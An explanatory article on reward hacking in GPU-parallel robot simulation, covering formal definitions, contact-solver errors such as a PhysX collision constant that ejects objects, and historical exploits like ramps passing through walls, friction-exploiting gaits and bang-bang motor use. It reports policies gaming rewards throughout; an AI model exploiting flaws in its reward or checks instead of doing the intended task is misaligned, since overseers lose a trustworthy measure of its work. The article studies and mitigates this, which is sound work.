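# Reward hacking and specification failures in massively parallel robot simulation

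## What is massively parallel robot training, and what counts as an exploit?

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. The program raises its score through behaviour the designer did not want. This happens in game-playing programs and language models. Robots add a complication because roboticists run much of the trial and error in physics simulators, all of which model some of the physics incorrectly.

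Since 2021 roboticists have been able to simulate thousands of copies of a robot at once on a single graphics processor (GPU), a practice known as massively parallel training. This has cut the time to train a walking controller from days to minutes, so a controller can go through a month of simulated practice before anyone has watched it walk.

### From observation to update

The trained controller, called a policy, is a neural network that turns observations into actions. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot from the company ANYbotics, to follow velocity commands across slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. Fifty times a second, the policy receives an observation: the commands, the speed and rotation of the torso, the direction of gravity, the position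 and velocity of every joint, its own previous action, and 108 measurements of the height of the ground nearby. It returns an action, a target position for each of the twelve joints. A simple feedback controller converts the targets into motor torques, and the simulator computes where the robot is a fiftieth of a second later.

The reward function then scores the result. It is ordinary code that the designer writes, in ANYmal's case a weighted sum of nine terms, and training maximises its output over time. The intended task is what the designer wants, here a robot that goes where the operator steers it and doesn't damage itself. The reward function only approximates that task, and the learning algorithm has no other information about it. Episode rules fix where each attempt starts and what ends it, which for ANYmal is a blow to the torso or a limit of 20 seconds. An environment is one simulated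 copy of the robot and its surroundings, together with its reward function and episode rules. A rollout is a recorded stretch of a policy acting in an environment.

The usual algorithm for improving a policy from rollouts is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The policy samples each action from a range of likely ones, so two robots in the same position try slightly different things. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from each situation, with distant rewards counting for less. PPO compares this prediction with what happened, then makes actions that led to more reward than predicted more probable and those that led to less reward less probable. Each batch of rollouts describes only the policy that produced it, so PPO keeps every change small. At the common setting of 0.2, it gives no further credit once a good action has become 20 per cent more likely than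 before. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), which trains a small two-legged walker this way, explains the limit as protection against updates large enough to ruin a gait the policy has already learned. After the update, PPO discards the batch and collects a new one.

That procedure includes no description of walking. If a robot gains reward because of a bug, PPO makes the actions responsible more likely, just as it would for a good stride.

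### Moving the physics onto the GPU

Before 2021, ordinary processors (CPUs) usually ran the physics and calculated the rewards while a GPU ran the neural networks, so data had to move between them at every step. Rudin and colleagues cite an estimate that this transfer can take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's own processing. The number of robots that could be simulated at once also depended on the number of CPU cores, so well-funded laboratories bought more of them. OpenAI used almost 30,000 cores to train a robot hand to handle a Rubik's cube.

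*GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) moved the physics to the GPU and put all the robots in one shared simulation, but it still sent their state back to the CPU to compute observations and rewards. In 2021, *Isaac Gym*, by Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, removed that transfer. Its simulator keeps the physics results in GPU memory as large arrays that hold the data for all the robots. The reward code and the policy read those arrays directly, and the policy's actions go straight back into the physics engine, so one instruction updates thousands of robots. OpenAI had needed 30 hours, 384 sixteen-core CPUs and eight GPUs to train a simulated hand to turn a cube to 20 target positions in a row. Isaac Gym reached the same result in about 50 minutes on one GPU.

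In each step, *mjlab*, a recent training framework (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026), applies the actions and advances the physics through several smaller sub-steps. It then checks the conditions that end an episode, adds up the reward, and resets any robot whose episode has ended. Finally, it issues new commands, applies any scheduled disturbances such as pushes, and computes the next observation. All the environments go through this sequence together. By default they share one description of the robot, and the framework gives each environment its own copy of a parameter such as friction only where the designer wants it to vary.

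Several such simulators are in use in 2026. NVIDIA's Isaac Lab succeeded Isaac Gym, and its latest version, 3.0, lets the user switch between two physics engines, NVIDIA's PhysX and the newer, open-source Newton (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research founded Newton, which bundles several solvers (the routines that compute motion and contact forces) behind one interface, including MuJoCo Warp, a GPU version of the MuJoCo engine that roboticists have used for over a decade. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* reports that MuJoCo Warp achieves speedups over MJX, an earlier GPU version, of 252 times for walking tasks and 475 times for manipulation on one workstation card. mjlab also runs on MuJoCo Warp. *Isaac Lab* (2025) lists ManiSkill3, which focuses on manipulation, among the modern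 GPU simulators. Genesis is an open-source engine that simulates soft materials and fluids as well as rigid robots.

### A month of walking in twenty minutes

In the ANYmal run, Rudin and colleagues trained a policy in under 20 minutes on one workstation GPU. They simulated 4,096 robots, a number they chose after trying several. Each robot took 24 steps between updates, which gave PPO a batch of 4,096 × 24 = 98,304 samples. Over 1,500 updates, the policy learned from 98,304 × 1,500 = 147,456,000 steps. At 50 steps per second, that is about 2.95 million seconds, or 34 days, of simulated experience.

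Each robot took 36,000 steps, which is 12 minutes of simulated time. Each therefore moved at roughly the speed of a real robot, and almost all of the speed-up came from simulating so many at once. The 24 steps between updates last less than half a second, so the policy changes about 42 times during a full 20-second episode.

Such short slices make the critic important, because it has to estimate all the reward that would have come after the half-second. Rudin and colleagues found that the time limit interfered with these estimates. A critic can learn to predict a fall, but it can't predict the time limit because the observations include no clock. A robot walking well at 19.9 seconds looks the same as one that has just started. If the algorithm treats reaching the time limit as a failure, good walking appears to lose all its future reward at random. They corrected this by adding the critic's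 estimate of the missing reward whenever a robot reached the time limit, which raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

The team also gave each robot its own ground friction, had the simulator push it every ten seconds, and added noise to its sensor readings. Varying physical parameters across environments like this is called domain randomisation, and it is meant to prepare a policy for a real robot whose exact properties are unknown. A robot that walked off the edge of its patch of terrain moved up to a harder one. Contact calculations take up much of the simulator's time, so the team gave collision shapes only to the feet, shanks, knees and torso, which meant the robot's other parts could pass through obstacles. The finished policy transferred to the physical ANYmal, which used it to walk up and down stairs.

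Earlier policies that used terrain measurements to walk over rough ground had needed between 82 and 120 hours of training. Training times since then have varied widely. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) states its training time in the title. The two-legged walker in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* took about two hours with 4,096 environments. At the slow end, *Learning Perceptive Platform Adaptive Locomotion Controllers for Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) reports about 30 hours on a single consumer GPU, with 450 environments and 60,000 updates. The fastest runs now take less than a minute. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) used four data-centre GPUs to train a humanoid to imitate 40 motion-capture clips in 0.86 minutes and to walk on rough terrain in 0.77. Instead of PPO, they used a method that learns a model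 of how the robot moves and improves the policy on short rollouts generated by that model. The policy therefore trains on an approximation of the simulator, which already differs from the real robot.

PPO remains in use alongside more sample-efficient algorithms partly because simulated experience is now so easy to generate. In the benchmark tasks of *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), PPO with 2,048 environments often reached good performance in less wall-clock time than two such algorithms, though the comparison used the default configurations for those two.

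### What counts as an exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) for the total under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

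J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ improves the policy by the first measure but makes it worse by the second. If the first measure is the reward function in the code (the proxy) and the second is the true reward, the inequalities describe training that raises the score while performance on the task gets worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. The worse plan scores higher on the proxy, so this pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. A plan that scores higher on the proxy leads by at least 1, and the kitchen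 can add at most 1 to the other plan's true score, so the other plan can tie but never do better.

The safe case depends on the robot having only a few whole-room plans to choose from. Expected reward is the sum, over every situation and action, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy ends up there, with later visits discounted. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some small change in the robot's behaviour will therefore raise one total and lower the other. Such a change is always available when the set of policies allows small changes in every direction. Skalse and colleagues prove that on any such set two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically, or if one of them gives all policies the same value. Restricting the set to policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't help. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions,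 but a robot's joint angles are continuous, so for robotics it is only a guide. It suggests that hardly any handwritten reward function is safe under unlimited optimisation.

Calling a reward "hackable" is therefore a weak claim, because the definition only requires that some change of policy raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and training may never find that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a narrower test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also adopts. The test starts from a reference policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true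 reward than the reference policy does. This works well where a decent reference exists. But a walking policy usually starts from random network weights, which make the robot fall over at once, and almost any policy earns more true reward than that.

For robots, it is more practical to define an exploit by its cause, as behaviour that earns high reward through an error or gap in the reward function, the episode rules or the simulator, without doing the intended task. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is training that raises the reward through exploits. The definition must include the simulator because the formal versions compare two reward functions in a single environment, while a robot has two environments, one simulated and one real. Even a perfect reward function will give a high score to a motion that is possible only in simulation. The designer's specification is therefore everything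 that determines the score. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) similarly attributes progress in robot walking to reset logic and simulator stability as well as to reward design and the learning algorithm.

Three invented cases show the difference. In all of them the designer wants a robot dog to walk to a door.

- **The reward function.** The code gives one point for every footfall, on the assumption that steps lead somewhere. The robot marches on the spot.
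- **The episode rules.** Every moment before arrival costs a small penalty for motor effort, and an episode ends when the torso touches the floor. The robot drops onto its chest immediately, because a very short attempt collects hardly any penalty.
- **The simulated physics.** A foot that sinks slightly into the simulated floor gets pushed out again with too much force. The robot stamps, and each stamp throws it towards the door faster than its motors could carry it.

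A large penalty for falling would fix the second case, so whether a problem belongs to the reward function or the episode rules depends a little on where the designer chooses to fix it. The third case is different because the robot does reach the door, and a designer who looked only at arrivals would find nothing wrong until the policy ran on a real floor.

Failure to learn is easy to distinguish from all of these because the reward stays low. A clumsy solution is harder to distinguish because its reward rises, as an exploit's does. Some of ANYmal's early policies crossed the terrain while dragging a leg. This was merely clumsy if the designer only wanted the robot to get across, but it exploited a gap in the reward function if the intended task included sparing the hardware. Poor performance on a real robot isn't always a sign of an exploit either. The physical ANYmal was less sure-footed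 than the simulated one because its laser scanner produced an imperfect map of the ground, and Rudin and colleagues limited its speed commands to 0.6 metres per second. The policy had learned to walk using better information than the real robot could supply.

Some behaviours are hard to classify as either exploits or legitimate solutions. Skalse and colleagues mention a result by Zhang and colleagues on Half-Cheetah, a standard test in which a flat, two-legged simulated runner earns reward for moving forward. Better optimisation produced a runner that turned cartwheels and beat all earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. Cartwheeling is a legitimate solution if the task was only to move forward.

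## How do policies exploit errors in simulated contact?

Robots walk and handle objects by pushing against things, so a policy's reward depends heavily on how the simulator computes contact. Only the physics engine's contact solver keeps simulated bodies from passing through each other. Solvers make small errors constantly and large ones occasionally, and a policy can learn to increase its reward by exploiting either.

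### How an engine handles two touching bodies

*ComFree-Sim* (Borse, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages that a typical engine goes through in every time step. The first is collision detection. A quick pass picks out the pairs of bodies close enough to touch. A slower pass then finds where the two bodies in each pair are nearest, which way their surfaces face there, and the signed distance between them, which is positive for a gap and negative for an overlap.

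The second stage, contact resolution, computes how hard the bodies push on each other and how fast they move afterwards. Touching bodies can push but not pull. The sideways force from friction can be at most μ times the force pressing the surfaces together, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The surfaces stick until the friction force reaches that limit, and then they slide. In the last stage, time integration, the engine moves every body at its new velocity until the step ends.

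The engine checks for contact only once per time step. If each step lasts 4 milliseconds, a foot coming down at 2 metres per second travels 8 mm between checks, so it could be 1 mm above the floor at one check and 7 mm inside it at the next. Engines reduce this by registering a contact shortly before the surfaces meet, but fast movements and approximate calculations still leave some bodies overlapping, which roboticists call interpenetration. Solid bodies can't overlap in reality, so no physical law determines how the engine should separate them.

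PhysX, the engine behind Isaac Gym, treats contact as a hard constraint. It pushes overlapping bodies apart within a single step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. The speed needed to remove an overlap of depth d in a step of length Δt is

v = d / Δt.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, 2026) found a median reported overlap of 21.5 mm in a task where a robot puts a can in a basket. Their simulator used 4-millisecond steps, so removing that overlap in one step requires a speed of about 5.4 metres per second (0.0215 m / 0.004 s). A can launched straight up at that speed would rise almost 1.5 metres, even though no motor supplied the energy.

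MuJoCo treats contact as a soft constraint and removes an overlap gradually over several steps. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, this took about 39 milliseconds with the default settings, a speed of only 0.56 metres per second for the same 21.5 mm overlap. But the bodies stay inside each other for longer. Borse and colleagues measured the overlap in MuJoCo Warp by dropping stacks of blocks, balls and cylinders about 5 cm across onto a flat box. With 2-millisecond steps, the average overlap was 1.7 mm and the standard deviation was 4.9 mm. Depth can't be negative, so a spread this wide means that most overlaps were shallow and a few were very deep.

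Slightly soft contact is often harmless. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that it can describe a rubber fingertip better than perfectly rigid contact does. In tight assembly, however, soft contact can let a part slide into place where the real part would jam. In general, soft contact tends to let objects pass where real ones would be blocked, while hard contact tends to produce unexplained energy. Because engines differ in this way, a behaviour that relies on one engine's errors may fail in another, which is why researchers run sim-to-sim tests.

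### Why fast simulation adds error

Training on thousands of robots requires cheap contact calculations, and the usual ways of making them cheaper all reduce accuracy.

The simplest way to reduce computation is to take larger time steps. Doubling the step halves the number of calculations per simulated second, but it also doubles the distance a body can travel between checks for contact. *Play2Perfect* (2026), which trains a robot arm and hand first to play with objects and then to assemble parts, runs its physics at 120 steps per second. At that rate, a body moving at 2 metres per second travels almost 17 mm in one step.

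Designers can also limit the solver's iterations. Contact forces depend on each other. In a stack of boxes, for example, the force under the bottom box depends on every contact above it. Most solvers start from a guess and improve it repeatedly, and the computation required often grows faster than the number of contacts. If the solver stops early, some contact forces are too large and others too small.

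The third way to reduce computation is to simplify the shapes. A mesh of a real object may have thousands of faces, so engines usually replace it with a few convex pieces, which have no dents or holes. Designers can also leave parts out of the collision calculation, as Rudin and colleagues did with much of the ANYmal robot's body. Shapes are harder to simplify for assembly because the exact shape determines whether the parts fit. In *IndustReal* (2023), Tang, Lin and colleagues estimate that accurate simulation of complicated parts can require 1,000 to 10,000 contacts for a single pair of bodies.

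Simulating contacts more accurately takes more GPU memory, which leaves room for fewer robots. *Play2Perfect* used 24,576 environments for the play phase but only 12,288 for assembly, because modelling the contacts needed more memory. According to *Physical AI*, the time step, collision shapes, solver tolerance and contact softness together determine which errors an optimiser can find.

### An audit of contact errors

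The audit of RoboTwin 2.0 by Zhou and colleagues shows how large these errors can get. The benchmark has 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots and scores a policy by how often it succeeds. In one episode, LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video along with its actions, placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure.

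To find such cases, Zhou and colleagues wrote SimuGuard, a tool that records every physics step. It flags any object that, on contact, starts moving faster than gravity or the robot could make it move. It can then replay the episode exactly or with one solver setting changed. On the can task, robotics engineers who reviewed the clips judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the flags were real errors, so the team relied on human review there.

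Contact errors clustered in five tasks in which the robot puts an object into a thin-walled container. They occurred in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failed episodes on these tasks, compared with 12 of 146 on the other 45 tasks. Overall, 52 of its 190 failed episodes (27%) contained a contact error.

An episode that contains a contact error might have failed anyway. Zhou and colleagues tested this by replaying the 40 failures with the same robot actions, but capping the speed at which PhysX could separate the object at 1 metre per second around the time of the error. Twenty-one then succeeded. RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations had the same problem, even though the scripts are given the exact position of every object. Of 22 failed demonstrations on the can task, 16 contained an ejection and 13 succeeded with the cap.

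#### A contact that was not there

The cause turned out to be a single constant in PhysX's collision detection. To find the distance between two convex pieces, the engine builds triangles from the offsets between their corners and uses them to home in on the closest points. A triangle with no area is useless for this, so version 5.3.1 discards a triangle with corners a, b and c if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

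with lengths in metres. The quantity inside the bars is twice the triangle's area. The test therefore rejects every triangle smaller than about 173 square millimetres, including a right-angled one with two sides of 1.8 cm. That is far from zero for an object the size of a basket wall.

After discarding a good triangle, the calculation can stop early with the wrong closest points. PhysX then measures from the wrong face of one piece and reports an overlap equal to the real gap plus that piece's thickness. In the can episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two pieces were typically 15 mm apart when PhysX reported a deep overlap. The solver removed this imaginary overlap in one step, changing the can's velocity by about 4.4 metres per second, close to the 5.4 from the simple calculation.

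PhysX 5.4.0 had already reduced the constant to 2⁻⁴⁶, but RoboTwin's simulator still contained the older version. When Zhou and colleagues changed only that constant, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on the five container tasks, against 89 with the original engine. Episodes with a contact error fell from 12 to none. On 39 other tasks, successes went from 721 to 719 out of 780, so the repair didn't make tasks easier in general. A second policy, HyVLA, improved from 269 to 290 successes in 300 container episodes. The repair also changed the simulated ranking of five policies to match their ranking on a real robot.

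#### How violently each engine separates bodies

In a separate stress test, Zhou and colleagues studied the effects of an overlap regardless of its cause. They removed the robot and started the can at rest in 300 positions in the basket, nearly all overlapping its walls by at least 5 mm. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and moved at least 4 cm.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed (m/s) | Time to remove the overlap (ms) |
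|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 | 2.6 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 | 1.4 |
| PhysX, separation capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 | 16.5 |
| PhysX, separation capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 169 |
| MuJoCo, default softness | 5% | 0.56 | 38.6 |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contacts | 42% | 1.99 | 10.6 |

More solver iterations almost doubled the exit speed in PhysX. Extra iterations help when the solver has stopped before reaching an accurate solution, but here they only made it remove the overlap faster. The engine mattered less than how quickly its settings made it separate the bodies. Stiffer contacts made MuJoCo throw the can far more often, and the exit speed in Bullet, a third engine, rose from about 1 to 10 metres per second when the team increased its error correction.

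A low speed cap alters legitimate contacts as well as false ones. With the 1 metre per second cap on throughout, LingBot-VA's success rate at placing various objects in a basket fell from 90 to 50 per cent. Repairing the false contact caused no such drop.

#### Errors that an optimiser could use

These errors mostly hurt the policies and aren't exploits in themselves. Zhou and colleagues audited finished policies, and nothing in the audit rewarded a policy for causing an ejection. But an optimiser could use errors of this kind if they happened during training.

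A few contact errors already helped the policy. On the five container tasks, 19 of LingBot-VA's successful episodes contained a contact error, and 10 of those failed when the team replayed them with the cap. An ejected can sometimes landed back in the basket. This is luck during evaluation, but in reinforcement learning the same bounce would earn a reward, and if some way of releasing the can produced it often enough, PPO would make that release more common. As a safeguard, *Physical AI* recommends rerunning a sample of successful rollouts with a smaller time step or slightly different contact settings, and discarding any behaviour that no longer works.

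The audit found another error that an optimiser could exploit in RoboLab, a benchmark that runs on NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. Objects sometimes stuck to a fully open gripper. In one episode, a plate rose 10 cm while touching a single finger, and a reward for lifting would treat this as if the robot had grasped the plate. An automatic rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes, and in 10 of the 20 that the team checked by eye, an object had stuck to the gripper or passed through it.

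The PhysX constant may matter less for massively parallel training, since later versions have corrected it. However, RoboDojo, a benchmark that runs PhysX on the GPU, also ejected objects in 7 of 40 episodes, and Zhou and colleagues haven't yet traced the false contacts there. Errors on the two MuJoCo benchmarks were rarer and slower, with 7 in 700 episodes and none above 1.6 metres per second. One of those benchmarks, LIBERO, started objects inside the floor or table in 650 of its 2,000 stored starting positions, but this hardly affected the scores because the objects came to rest before the policy acted.

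### Optimisers that found the errors

Optimisers exploited errors in simulated contact long before simulators ran on GPUs. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that swam and walked, by repeatedly keeping the best performers and varying their bodies and controllers. Sims warned that evolution would find any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error. Some of the creatures gained energy by clapping parts of their bodies together, because the simulator handled the collision wrongly. Joel Lehman and colleagues later included this case in a collection of surprising results from artificial evolution, along with soft-bodied creatures that sank into the floor between time steps and used the force that pushed them out. The robot dog that stamps its way to a door is an invented example of the same kind of exploit.

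These creatures came from evolutionary search, which needs only a score and many attempts, without PPO, a neural network critic or any knowledge of the simulator's code.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to Lehman's collection, recounts a well-known case from reinforcement learning, the 2020 hide-and-seek experiments of Baker and colleagues. Two teams of simulated agents played in a MuJoCo arena with movable boxes, walls and ramps. The seekers learned to use the ramps to get over the hiders' walls. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, so that it passed through the outer wall and out of the seekers' reach.

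The reward function was reasonable here, since the hiders were supposed to stay hidden and they did. The problem was that a ramp could pass through a wall, probably because MuJoCo's soft contacts allow some overlap between objects under pressure. The seekers also learned to ride across the arena on top of boxes, but this had a different cause. The designers had let the agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

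### Gaits that relied on faulty friction

Walking policies can also exploit errors in simulated friction, which are harder to see than a ramp passing through a wall. A real foot usually needs a larger sideways force to start slipping than to keep slipping. A simulator has to reproduce that change in discrete time steps, so a foot near the limit may grip slightly too long or slip too early. A policy that takes many quick steps can exploit the error each time a foot lands.

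Ordonez-Apraez, Agudo and colleagues (2021), in *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples*, describe gaits of this kind in two light robots, the four-legged Solo and the two-legged Bolt. They trained both in Bullet with soft actor-critic, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward favoured staying upright and on course while using little torque and power. In one version, an episode ended if the robot strayed too far from the required speed or drifted sideways, but the gait was otherwise unrestricted.

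Every training run for both robots quickly settled on an irregular, unnatural gait. Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues report that these gaits exploited the simulator's inaccurate transition from static to sliding friction and its omission of effects such as motor behaviour and joint friction. They didn't separate these causes, so the contribution of contact friction alone is unknown.

In a second version, the robot's centre of mass also had to stay close to the path of a weight bouncing on a spring, a simple model of how many animals run. Solo now trotted and Bolt ran, both with regular strides. Yet the unnatural gaits had matched or beaten the realistic ones on learning speed, stability and energy use. A designer would have found no reason in the training log to prefer the realistic gaits, and the difference was obvious only on video.

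An odd gait isn't always an exploit, though. Both robots also took short, rapid steps with almost straight legs, which the authors attribute to the lack of springy muscles in the simulation. Standing on straight legs takes little torque, so this is a sensible way for a robot without springs to save energy. All the tests were in simulation, so we don't know how badly the unnatural gaits would have done on the physical robots.

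### Pegs that pass through the socket

Simulated contact must be much more accurate for assembly than for walking. IndustReal, which Tang and colleagues built in Isaac Gym, trains a robot arm to put pegs into holes and gears onto shafts, with clearances of about half a millimetre. A 1 mm overlap between simulated parts would be twice that clearance, though it would hardly matter under a walking robot's foot. It could let a simulated peg slide into the hole at an angle that would jam a real one.

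IndustReal's reward measures how far 1,000 points on the peg's surface are from where that surface should end up. This shows how close the peg is to its final position, but not what it passed through on the way. Tang and colleagues warn that a policy can gain reward by exploiting inaccurate collisions, and that what it learns is then unlikely to work on a real robot. Their ordinary training methods were enough for picking up and moving the pegs, but succeeded at insertion only about 12 per cent of the time.

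One of their remedies, the simulation-aware policy update, changes how much each episode counts. For every environment, a program on the GPU takes the shapes and positions of the peg and socket and carries out the following check:

1. It samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg.
2. It converts their positions to the socket's frame of reference.
3. It finds the nearest point on the socket's surface for each one.
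4. For points inside the socket's material, it calculates the depth, and it returns the largest depth found.

If the maximum depth d in an episode exceeds 1 mm, the update ignores that episode's return, the total reward it collected. This is the filter. If d is smaller, the return is multiplied by the weight

1 − tanh(d/ε),

where ε is a length that sets how quickly the weight falls. With no overlap the weight is 1 and the episode counts in full. It drops to 0.54 when d is half of ε, to 0.24 when d equals ε, and to 0.04 at twice ε. A policy that inserts the peg cleanly therefore earns more than one that reaches the same position by cutting through the wall. The method assumes a positive return, because shrinking a negative one would make a bad episode look better.

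Tang and colleagues compared four versions of training: no overlap check, the filter alone, the weight alone, and both together. They tested each with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. They also counted successes under several standards, from accepting every insertion to accepting only those in which the overlap stayed below 0.5 mm. The combination succeeded in 84.9 to 87.6 per cent of trials across these standards. Under both the strictest and the most lenient standards, none of the other three versions got above 40 per cent.

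The overlaps more likely disrupted learning than taught the policies to cheat. If policies trained without the check had learned to push pegs through walls, their success rate should have been high when every insertion counted, but it stayed below 40 per cent. Some episodes would have rewarded motions that worked only because of a collision error and would have failed from a slightly different starting position. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding overlaps harms training, but weaker evidence that the policies had mastered an exploit. It also doesn't explain why the filter and the weight worked only in combination.

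The finished system worked on a physical arm, with success rates of 83 to 99 per cent over 600 trials, without domain randomisation of the physics. These results can't be attributed to the overlap check alone, because Tang and colleagues also introduced a better reward, a schedule of gradually harder starting positions, and a correction to the robot's commands that reduced positioning errors on the real arm.

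Poor transfer can have other causes in assembly too, as it did for ANYmal with its imperfect map of the ground. In *SPARR*, Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026) trained policies in Isaac Lab for ten two-part assemblies, chosen because success in simulation exceeded 99 per cent. The same policies had only moderate success on a real robot. Another half hour of training on that robot, using camera images to correct the original policy's actions, raised success to between 95 and 100 per cent. Guo and colleagues attribute the initial drop to differences between simulated and real physics and to errors of up to 1 mm in each horizontal direction in the robot's estimate of the socket's position. An error that size can make a policy miss the hole even if it never used an overlap in training.

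## How do policies exploit idealised motors and unlimited commands?

To simplify the calculation, simulators usually assume that a robot's joint motors instantly deliver any torque (turning force) the software commands. A policy trained with such motors can come to depend on movements that no real motor can make. Many training tasks also set no sensible limit on the commands.

### From a command to a torque

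Like ANYmal's policy, most walking policies output target angles, not torques. In *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder to change a light bulb, the policy outputs one number a for each joint 50 times a second. The software multiplies it by a scale factor s and adds the joint's angle in the standing pose, q₀, which gives the target:

q* = q₀ + s·a.

A proportional-derivative (PD) controller, running 200 times a second, turns the target into a torque:

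τ = kp(q* − q) − kd·q̇,

where q is the joint's current angle and q̇ its speed. The first term acts like a spring stretched between the joint and the target, with stiffness kp. The second acts like a damper. The simulator then clips the torque to the motor's limit.

With a soft spring, the joint usually doesn't reach the target before the policy issues a new one. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* that such a policy really controls torque, even though its outputs look like positions.

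*PROOF* (2026), for example, trains the Unitree Go2 robot dog with a knee kp of 25 newton-metres (Nm) per radian, a kd of 0.5, a torque limit of 30 Nm and a scale factor of 0.25. Suppose the knee is at rest in its default pose and can bend another 0.6 radians (an invented figure) before it hits a mechanical stop. A target at the stop produces 25 × 0.6 = 15 Nm, half the torque limit. Full torque needs a target 30/25 = 1.2 radians away, which is 0.6 radians (34 degrees) beyond the stop. The policy sets that target with an action of 1.2/0.25 = 4.8.

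An action of 100 would put the target 25 radians away, almost four full turns. The PD formula then gives 625 Nm, which the simulator clips to the same 30 Nm. Above 4.8, a larger action doesn't increase the initial torque, but it keeps the motor at its limit for longer as the knee moves. A policy with very large actions therefore uses the motor as a switch between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other.

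### What a perfect motor leaves out

A fixed torque limit ignores speed. A spinning electric motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, so the available torque falls as the motor speeds up. Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, use a simple approximation for a joint turning in the direction of the torque:

τ ≤ τmax(1 − q̇/q̇max).

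If available torque falls linearly to zero at top speed, a motor with the Go2's limits of 30 Nm and 30 radians per second can produce 15 Nm at half speed, where it reaches its maximum mechanical power of 225 watts. A simulator that only clips torque at 30 Nm would allow 450 watts at half speed and nearly 900 watts just below top speed. Rewards for running or jumping encourage a policy to use this extra power.

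Real motors also respond late. A policy running at 50 Hz can reverse its command every 20 milliseconds. If the command takes 15 milliseconds to take effect, the old torque continues for three-quarters of that interval, and a correction meant to steady the leg can arrive when the leg is already swinging back. Gear friction, springs in the transmission and the rotor's inertia also make real motors behave differently from idealised ones.

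### Why switching between extremes can be optimal

Control theorists have known since the 1950s that the fastest way to move a system is often to push as hard as possible one way and then the other, a strategy called bang-bang control. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) uses the same theory to explain why policies trained by reinforcement learning so often choose actions at the limits of the allowed range.

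Take a robot whose state s changes according to

ṡ = f(s) + g(s)a, with −1 ≤ a ≤ 1.

The reward is r(s) − c(a), where c is the cost of acting. Let p measure how much a small change in the state would add to future reward. The best action at each moment then maximises

p·g(s)·a − c(a).

Without a penalty on actions, the quantity being maximised is linear in the action a, so it is largest at a = +1 when p·g(s) is positive and at a = −1 when p·g(s) is negative. A penalty of a² makes it a parabola that peaks at a = p·g(s)/2, so intermediate actions are optimal whenever that value lies between −1 and +1. The same argument holds for a PD controller, because the torque increases linearly with the action until it reaches its limit.

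Seyde and colleagues tested this by restricting policies to the two extremes. With PPO and three other algorithms, these policies did about as well on most of a standard set of simulated tasks as ordinary policies, which can also choose anything in between. The ordinary policies also drifted to the extremes, especially on walking and running tasks. Ha and colleagues describe the result in a common MuJoCo humanoid task, where a reward for moving forward often produces a figure that glides along with its joints vibrating at high frequency.

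The bang-bang policies were as robust to simulated delays and sensor noise as the ordinary ones. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the robot's inertia smoothed out the switching. The problem is therefore easy to miss in simulation, where motors don't overheat and gears don't wear. Fey and colleagues broke two links of a real robot arm while developing throwing and lifting policies, and had to reinforce the arm.

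Penalising large or abrupt actions discourages switching, but it can also stop a policy from exploring. When Seyde and colleagues made rewards rare and added an action penalty, ordinary policies earned no reward on two tasks because they learned to avoid the penalty by hardly moving.

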